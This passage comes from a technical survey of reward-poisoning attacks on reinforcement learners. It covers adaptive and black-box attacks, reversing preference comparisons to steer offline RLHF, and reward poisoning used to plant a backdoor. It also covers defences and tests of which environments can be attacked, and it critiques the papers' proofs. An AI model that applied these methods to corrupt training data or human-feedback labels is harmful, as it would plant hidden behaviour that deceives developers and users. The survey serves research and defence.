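The last step saves the budget for moments when the learner is easy to influence. Sun and colleagues define an update's stability radius as the smallest change to the batch that moves the next policy by more than some amount δ, so a small radius means the learner is easy to influence at that update. According to their main text, a change smaller than the radius lowers the policy's value by at most an amount proportional to δ². Their proof also has a term proportional to δ, which exceeds the δ² term when δ is very small, so the guarantee is weaker than the one in the main text.

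The attacker doesn't need to know the environment because it looks only one update ahead. Unlike FAA, it can't plan a route to a state that the learner rarely visits, so on the chain it would probably have to wait for the learner to return to the wall on its own.

The attacker needs to know a lot about the learner. The white-box version of the attack copies the learner's network at every update. The version that Sun and colleagues call black-box trains its own copy on the same poisoned batches, which works only if the attacker knows which algorithm the learner uses.

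In most of their experiments, the attacker tried to lower the learner's reward. The black-box attack lowered it in the setting they tested, though less effectively than the white-box attack, and random changes to the rewards sometimes helped the learner. In CartPole and LunarLander, they used a target policy of always moving right. Learners adopted it under attack, but a policy that takes the same action everywhere is about the easiest one to teach a network.

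Xu and colleagues object that this attacker needs more computing power than the learner and has to see a whole batch before changing the first reward in it, which is impossible if the learner updates after every step. In one test with a simulated swimmer, Xu and Singh's fixed penalty was about as effective as Sun and colleagues' attack and ran about 50 times faster.

### Finding false rewards during training

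In *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, Li, Zhang and Wu (2024) describe an attacker that tries to make every target action's Q-value exceed the others in its state by a set margin, while minimizing the sum of squared changes to the rewards. Zhang and colleagues' fixed attack also computes false rewards from chosen Q-values, but it needs the transition probabilities. Li and colleagues instead estimate the false rewards from the learner's own experience.

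The attacker keeps a table Q̄ of the Q-values it wants and a table r̄ of false rewards. After the learner takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, the attacker updates the false reward:

r̄(s, a) ← r̄(s, a) + α [ Q̄(s, a) − γ Q̄(s′, π†(s′)) − r̄(s, a) ]

This is roughly Q-learning in reverse, since the attacker looks for rewards that fit the Q-values rather than Q-values that fit the rewards. A second update adjusts Q̄ to bring the false rewards closer to the true ones and to push the target actions toward having the highest Q-values.

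The attacker can also falsify the next state that the learner observes. It sometimes replaces the true next state with a random one that the same action could have reached, and it adjusts the probability of doing so during the attack. The attacker therefore has to know in advance which states each action can lead to, but it doesn't need to know how likely they are or what algorithm the learner uses.

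Li and colleagues tested the attack on a Q-learner in a small maze, where the attacker wanted the learner to take a route through penalty squares. In all five runs, the learner came to prefer the wrong turn at the fork, on average by the intended margin of 1.0. But at every iteration the simulation gave the learner one sample of every action in every square, so the learner never had to move through the maze. The test therefore leaves out the problem that makes attacks on the chain slow.

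The attack also raised the reward for the wrong turn, so it has to keep changing rewards after it succeeds, and the total perturbation grows in proportion to time. Li and colleagues left a proof of convergence to future work. In 2025 they and three others published *Online reward poisoning in reinforcement learning with convergence guarantee*, which *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* cites.

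The three researchers who wrote the 2024 paper also contributed to *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which used reward poisoning to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the learner meets a trigger. The target states of such an attack are those that contain the trigger.

### What each attacker has to know

The table adds FAA and U2 for comparison.

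| Attack | Knowledge of the environment | Knowledge of the learner | Uses the learner's progress? | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | Transition probabilities | Q-table, learning rate, discount factor, exploration rate | Yes, at every step | Bound on off-target rounds |
| U2 | States, actions, starting probabilities, noise level; estimates the rest | That it reliably finds good policies; discount factor | No | Near white-box cost over a large population |
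| Rangi and colleagues | Limits on mean rewards, noise level, episode length; estimates rewards | That its regret grows like √T | No | Total perturbation of order √T if rewards are unbounded |
| *When Can You Poison Rewards?* | Features of each action; estimates the rest | That it plans optimistically with a model | Only to check that stage one has worked | Order T^(3/4) if both stages succeed |
| Sun and colleagues | None | Its algorithm, and in the white-box version its network | Yes, at every batch | None |
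| Xu and Singh | States and actions | That it learns efficiently | No | Only if the target policy is optimal under the false rewards and the learner finds it |
| Li and colleagues | Which states each action can reach; estimates the rest | None, beyond that it learns from rewards | No | None in the 2024 paper |

The attacks that respond to the learner's progress at every step or batch are the ones that require the attacker to know its algorithm. The others, such as U2, cannot make the learner switch to the chosen policy any faster than it learns.

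### Live human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people usually compare two outputs and say which is better. The online form collects these comparisons while the policy is learning. An attacker among the raters can reverse a comparison but can't assign a penalty of −9.1, so the attack with unlimited penalties doesn't apply directly.

Much of the theory concerns stored preference comparisons. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) study how many false comparisons an attacker must add to a dataset to bring the trained policy close to a target. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, they show that this number grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

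That paper studies an attacker who reverses existing comparisons instead. It proves that, for a simple class of policies, each reversal shifts the gradient, the direction in which training moves the policy, by an amount that doesn't depend on the current policy. The attacker can therefore choose all its reversals before training starts, by looking for a set whose shifts add up to the one it needs. In a test with 50 real comparisons, the paper's algorithms found the seven reversals that led to the target policy. This was a favourable case, because the experimenters had built the target from seven reversals.

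This shortcut works because the comparisons already exist when the attacker chooses which ones to reverse. In live training, a reversed comparison changes the policy, which changes the outputs people compare next, so the attacker can't choose all its reversals in advance.

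## 2023 to 2026: learners and environments that resist

So far, every learner has treated its rewards as genuine. A learner that allows for tampering can do better, especially if it knows how the attacker chooses the false rewards. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) presents such a defence. The attacker rewrites the whole reward table before the learner sees it, making the smallest change (in sum of squares) that makes the target policy outperform every other policy by a margin ε. The learner knows the transition probabilities and ε, but not the true rewards.

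### Working backward from the false rewards

Suppose the learner has three actions in a single state, the attacker wants it to choose A, and ε = 0.1.

| Action | True reward | False reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The learner sees only the last column. A has the highest reward, so A must be the target. B is exactly 0.1 behind, which fits an attacker raising A and lowering B just far enough. C is 0.15 behind, so an attacker making the smallest possible change would have had no reason to alter it. The true rewards must therefore be 0.55 − x for A, 0.45 + x for B and 0.40 for C, for some unknown x ≥ 0. If the learner chooses A and B equally often, x cancels out and the learner earns 0.5 on average. It would earn 0.2 if it believed the false rewards and 0.8 if it knew the true ones.

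With many states, the learner looks for policies that differ from the target in one state and trail it by exactly ε. It then picks the policy with the highest score under the false rewards, subject to one constraint for each of these near-misses, which ensures that undoing the suspected change could not lower its score. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the resulting policy earns at least as much under the true rewards as under the false ones. In a test with four states, the target policy scored −0.42 under the true rewards, the defence 0.03 and the best policy 0.34. (The caption attaches −0.42 to the false rewards, but the comparison it goes on to make works only the other way round.)

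The defence depends heavily on ε. If the learner in the example assumed a margin of 0.05, it would find no action exactly 0.05 behind, treat the rewards as unaltered, and choose A.

### Learning the attacker's margin

Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023), in *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, let the learner find the right margin by trial and error. The interaction lasts T rounds, and each round has new true rewards but the same states, actions and transition probabilities. In each round:

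1. The attacker picks a margin from a finite list, and the learner picks the margin it will assume.
2. The attacker sees the true rewards and rewrites the whole table.
3. The learner sees the false table and computes a defensive policy.
4. The attacker observes that policy, the learner's assumed margin and the probabilities with which it chose it. The learner finds out how well its policy scored under the true rewards.

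The attacker has no limit on total perturbation and chooses its margins with a no-regret algorithm. It adapts by learning how the defender behaves, but it does not read a Q-table or change individual rewards during training, so the results do not cover the Fast Adaptive Attack (FAA).

The defence for arbitrary sequences of true rewards, Exp3-DARP, treats each possible margin as an arm of a bandit. It uses Exp3, a standard algorithm that chooses arms at random and shifts probability toward those that have done well. Its regret is the amount by which it falls short of the best single margin in hindsight, and with D margins this is at most of order

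√(T D log D)

For 20 margins and 10,000 rounds, this is about 770, or 0.08 per round, ignoring a constant. No defence can improve on √T growth here, even with access to the true rewards and the attacker's probabilities after each round.

A second algorithm, OMDUCB-DARP, does better when the true rewards are independent draws from one distribution. It needs the extra feedback just mentioned, and its regret depends on how much the attacker's probabilities change from round to round. The regret is of order log T if the attacker always uses the same margin, T^(1/4) if the attacker uses Hedge, a standard no-regret algorithm, and T^(1/3) for a wider class of learning attackers, up to logarithmic factors.

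Nika and colleagues also show that less informed defences can have regret proportional to T. A learner that ignores the false table and relies on past true rewards can have such regret even without an attacker, because the next round's rewards may be quite different from past ones. A learner that uses the false table without knowing how the attacker constructs it can fail if the attacker switches between two methods of construction.

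In a navigation task with nine states and two actions, the target policy scored −0.26 and the best policy 0.45. Over 10,000 rounds, regret grew linearly for a learner with no defence and one that always assumed a margin of 0.5. Exp3-DARP settled much sooner than a version of Exp3 that searched directly among all 512 policies, because it had only 20 margins to try.

These results are strong, but the defender has an unusual amount of information. Unlike the Q-learner on the chain, it knows the attacker's method and receives an uncorrupted score after every round.

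### What a corruption-robust learner costs to attack

Other learners, called corruption-robust, assume a limit on the total corruption C but not a particular method of attack. Their regret guarantees weaken gradually as C increases. Rangi and colleagues cite BARBAR-RL, an algorithm by Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021) that has regret of order √T + C² over T episodes when the attacker can see the learner's actions. The regret is calculated from true rewards, and C includes changes to both transitions and rewards.

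Over a million episodes, ignoring constants, the regret bound is 1,000 without an attack. An attack of size C = 100 raises it to 11,000, so the learner still loses at most 0.011 per episode on average. If the target policy is worse than the best policy by 0.1 per episode, a learner that followed it nearly all the time would have regret of about 100,000. The bound allows this only if C² is at least 99,000, so the attacker needs a C of about 315 or more.

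In general, an attacker whose total corruption grows more slowly than √T cannot make this learner follow an inferior policy in nearly all episodes. However, an attacker can steer some bandit learners with total corruption only on the order of log T.

Corruption-robust learning protects only against small amounts of corruption. BARBAR-RL has √T regret when there is no attack, and Rangi and colleagues prove that an attacker who can change both rewards and actions can control any learner with √T regret using about √T total corruption. The protection therefore ends at about the amount of corruption that known attacks already require.

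### Looking for inconsistent rewards

An attack that responds to the Q-table often gives different rewards for the same action in the same state, and a learner could look for this. In the FAA run on the chain, the learner receives −0.089 for its first attacked move left from state 3 and −0.080 for the next. For moving left from state 2, it receives −0.100 and then −0.173. True rewards on the chain never vary, so one repeated move would reveal the attack.

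Noisy rewards make this check much harder. If the true rewards had a standard deviation of 0.1, the learner would need about 15 visits before the change and 15 after it to distinguish a shift of 0.073 from chance at two standard errors. With a standard deviation of 1, it would need about 1,500 of each, but FAA takes only about 35 steps. Checking later might not help, because the bonus at the wall eventually settles at a constant value. Rewards can also change without an attack, for example when users' tastes shift. A fixed attack passes the check by design, which is what Huang and Zhu meant by stealth.

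It is unclear whether anyone has tested this check against an adaptive attack. In *Multi-Environment Training Against Reward Poisoning Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bouhaddi and Adi (2023) propose an algorithm that they say can both detect reward poisoning and defend against it. Their aim is broader than comparing repeated rewards, and their work doesn't settle how well that comparison would work against FAA.

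### When features tie rewards together

Sometimes the way a learner generalises is enough to protect it. Suppose a recommender predicts a video's reward from its length alone. A ten-minute video earns 0.8 and a five-minute one earns 0.4, so the recommender learns a weight of 0.08 per minute. An attacker wants it to recommend the five-minute video.

This learner will prefer the shorter video only if it estimates that extra minutes reduce the reward, and every unaltered reward of 0.4 for a five-minute video is evidence against that. If the learner kept a separate average for each video, the attacker could lower the reward for the longer one, as in the earlier bandit attacks.

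If the learner fits its weight by least squares, we can calculate how much the attacker must perturb the rewards to overcome this evidence. In units of ten minutes, the two videos have lengths 1 and 0.5. The weight has the same sign as the sum of length × reward over all past recommendations. Each five-minute video adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to that sum, and a perturbation of size δ can lower it by at most δ. To keep the sum negative, the attacker needs perturbations with a total size of at least 0.2 for every five-minute video the learner has recommended, or 200,000 over a million such recommendations.

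*When Can You Poison Rewards?* turns this kind of reasoning into a general test for linear Markov decision processes, the feature-based environments that the paper's black-box attack also assumes. The reward for action a in state s at step h of an episode is the inner product φ(s, a)·θ_h, where φ(s, a) is the vector of the action's d features in that state and θ_h is the vector of true reward weights at that step. A tabular environment is the special case in which each state-action pair has its own feature.

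### The program that computes ε*

The test asks whether the attacker can find false weights θ†_h under which the target policy leads by a positive margin. It computes

ε* = the largest ε for which some false weights satisfy all three constraints:

1. Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε for every off-target action a
2. φ(s, π†(s))·θ†_h = φ(s, π†(s))·θ_h
3. the length of the vector θ†_h is at most √d

Constraints 1 and 2 apply at every step and in every state that the target policy visits. Q† is the value, under the false rewards, of taking an action and then following the target policy. Q† is linear in the false weights, so the program is convex and standard software can solve it.

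Constraint 1 makes every deviation unattractive. Constraint 2 keeps the rewards for target actions at their true values, so the attacker doesn't have to change any rewards once the learner complies. Constraint 3 limits the size of the false rewards. In the video example, constraint 2 fixes the weight at its true value, so the shorter video trails by 0.4 whatever the attacker does, and ε* = −0.4. Without constraint 2, the attacker could change the weight from 0.8 to −1 and give the shorter video a lead of 0.5, but it would then have to change that video's reward by 0.9 every time the learner chose it, indefinitely.

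By the theorem, an attacker can install the target policy at a total cost that grows more slowly than T if and only if ε* is positive. For one-step episodes, this condition reduces to one that Wang, Xu and Wang proved for linear bandits in 2022.

### If ε* is positive

The attacker uses the false weights to set rewards for off-target actions and in states the target policy never visits. As with the earlier penalty-only attacks, the learner's regret then limits how often it deviates, so the cost grows more slowly than T.

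This half of the proof has a gap because Q† assumes that a learner that deviates will then return to the target policy, but constraint 1 does not enforce this in states the target policy never visits. Suppose the recommender first picks a category, and that pick earns no reward. Category 1 contains only the five-minute video. Category 2 contains the ten-minute video and a clip whose reward depends on a separate feature. The target policy picks category 1, but would pick the clip if it were in category 2.

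If false rewards can't be negative, the attacker can reduce the clip's reward to 0. The program then compares 0.4 for category 1 with 0 for category 2 and calculates a margin of 0.4. But the learner can skip the clip and pick the ten-minute video for 0.8, a reward fixed by the honest rewards for the five-minute video. The paper describes the same difficulty when it extends the program to sets of target policies, where it requires all the policies in a set to visit the same states. This problem doesn't arise with an ordinary table, because the attacker can lower every reward in the unvisited states separately.

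### If ε* is negative

The other half of the proof is about one learner, LSVI-UCB, which fits its Q-values to the features by least squares and adds a bonus for actions it has little data on. Suppose a small amount of reward poisoning made it follow the target policy in nearly all episodes.

1. The learner would then take each target action a number of times proportional to T. The total perturbation grows more slowly than that, so its average effect on the estimates for those actions shrinks to zero.
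2. The learner's estimates are therefore correct in every direction of feature space that the target actions cover. The attacker can influence only the remaining directions.
3. The learner still chooses the target actions, so its estimates must rank them at least as high as the others, apart from errors that vanish as T grows.
4. Combining the correct part of the estimates with the part the attacker influenced gives false weights that satisfy the program with ε of at least 0. This contradicts the assumption that ε* is negative.

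The appendix proves only this strictly negative case. For ε* = 0, the paper relies on a brief argument that considers only false rewards the program allows.

The learner in the proof also differs from the original LSVI-UCB. The original algorithm's least-squares fit includes a constant regularisation term, which pulls the weights toward zero. In the proof, this term grows like √t to keep the weights small enough for constraint 3. This change raises the learner's regret bound from order √T to T^(3/4). The paper's claim that robust environments protect standard algorithms therefore goes somewhat further than its proof.

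The theorem calls an environment attackable only if every no-regret learner can be steered with a small total change to the rewards, so one resistant learner is enough to make an environment "intrinsically robust". Other learners in that environment may still be vulnerable. In the video example, the least-squares learner resists, but a small total change to the rewards would steer a learner that keeps a separate average for each video.

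### The 2020 threshold and the 2022 counterexample

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* relates its test to Δ3, the perturbation cap that always suffices for a fixed attack. With an ordinary table and a cap of Δ in place of constraint 3, it gives

ε* = 2(Δ − Δ3)/(1 + γ)

The formula follows from the fixed attack that Zhang and colleagues constructed. That attack shifts the gap between two actions by 2Δ/(1 + γ). The largest gap it has to overcome is 2Δ3/(1 + γ), and the lead that remains is the difference. On the chain, Δ3 is 0.132, so a cap of 0.2 gives a lead of 2 × 0.068/1.9 = 0.072. This matches the lead that left has over right at the wall in the false rewards computed earlier, 0.352 against 0.280.

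The formula is positive exactly when the cap exceeds Δ3, so it recovers the 2020 threshold. But it describes a different problem from the program, because the proof never uses constraint 2 and the fixed attack violates it by adding 0.135 to the reward for every push against the wall. Without that constraint, a lead larger than 0.072 is possible. An attacker with a cap of 0.2 could set the reward to 0.1 for every ordinary target move, 1.0 for the goal and −0.3 for every off-target move. Every state would then be worth 1.0 and every deviation 0.6, for a lead of 0.4.

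With constraint 2, the answer depends on where episodes start. If they can start in any state, pushing against the wall forever is worth −1.0 at its true reward. Moving right is worth at least 0.185 even after the largest possible deduction, so ε* is about −1.185. The attacker can install the policy but has to keep altering rewards to maintain it. If every episode starts in state 4, the target policy never visits the wall, so the program leaves out the one state where the attacker wants to change the learner's behavior. It classifies the target as attackable because the learner already does what the attacker wants in every state the policy visits.

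The paper also applies its test to Rangi and colleagues' two-state counterexample and reports ε* = −0.1, which matches the shortfall of 0.1 found earlier. Both results depend on the rule that false rewards can't go below 0. The printed program leaves out this rule, and its looser constraint 3 would allow a false reward of −1 for every switch, so staying would lead by at least 0.9. The environment is therefore robust because of the limit on individual rewards.

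### The black-box attack

An attacker who doesn't know the environment can't solve the program directly. The paper's two-stage attack first gives false rewards for both target actions and other actions, then switches to penalizing only the other actions. The total attack cost is of order T^(3/4).

In the first stage, the attacker keeps a cautious estimate of the target policy's lead. It takes the lead its chosen Q-values would give if it knew the transition probabilities, then subtracts twice its accumulated uncertainty about them. Once this estimate passes a preset threshold, the attacker stops adjusting the false rewards. The learner then faces a fixed environment in which the target policy is best, and soon follows it in most episodes. The attacker still sees the true rewards in those episodes and uses them to estimate how much better each off-target action really is. In the second stage,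 it sets every penalty above that estimate plus a margin of error.

The cost bound comes from an assumption about the learner's regret in the second stage, which is taken to be at most of order

√T × (1 + √T₁ + √T/√T₁)

where T₁ is the length of the first stage. The √T₁ term reflects the learner's off-target actions during the first stage, and the last term reflects the attacker's remaining estimation error. Multiplying out gives the two main terms of the cost bound stated earlier.

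The attack requires an optimistic, model-based learner. The paper uses a known regret bound for this learner in fixed environments, but it assumes the bound above, which must hold after a first stage full of false rewards.

The second stage's penalties must not affect target actions, so they can use only directions of feature space that those actions don't cover. But the attacker's estimates come from episodes in which the learner took target actions, and these episodes contain no information about the uncovered directions. A longer first stage therefore can't reduce the margin of error in those directions. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the second stage finds large enough penalties.

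### Testing the prediction

To try the test on more realistic tasks, the paper uses CTRL, a method that trains neural networks to produce features that make a task approximately linear. The result varies from run to run. The experimenters repeated the training and stopped it early to obtain 100 linear versions of each task with a positive ε* and 100 without.

Each attack aimed to produce unnatural behavior. In HalfCheetah, the aim was to make a simulated two-legged runner run backward. In MountainCar, it was to make the car head for the wrong hill, and in Pendulum, to make the learner hold the pendulum sideways instead of upright. In FrozenLake, a small grid world, the attack succeeded if the learner failed to reach the goal.

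The experimenters attacked each version with the white-box method for up to 20,000 episodes. They fitted a straight line to the early growth of total perturbation and checked whether later growth fell below it. They also checked whether the learner behaved as the attacker wanted.

| Task | Rated vulnerable: cost levelled off | Rated vulnerable: attacker's goal met | Rated robust: cost kept climbing | Rated robust: attacker's goal not met |
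|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The test clearly separates the versions in which this attack works from those in which it doesn't. It is much less informative about the tasks themselves, since every task appears on both sides of the table. Whether HalfCheetah counts as vulnerable, for example, depends on which features a particular training run produced. The paper's conclusion refers to predicting attacks in the original environments, but its discussion of the theorem cautions that the guarantee may not hold there.

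The robust columns are also weaker evidence than the vulnerable ones. The attack takes its false rewards from the same program that supplies the rating, and when ε* is not positive, the program has no false rewards that put the target policy ahead. A failure therefore shows only that this attack doesn't work, and a different one might. Some of the success criteria are also loose. In MountainCar, the attack counts as successful if the car's average position is left of where it started, and in FrozenLake, it would count as successful even if the learner had learned nothing.

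A further experiment measured how often input errors changed the rating in artificial environments with 20 states, five actions and ten features. Random errors in the reward weights mattered mainly near the boundary. At the highest noise level, ratings with ε* between −0.1 and 0.1 stayed the same in 60% of cases, compared with at least 98% for ratings outside that range. Errors in the transition probabilities never changed a rating. Even small errors in the features often did, and the features are the part CTRL has to learn.
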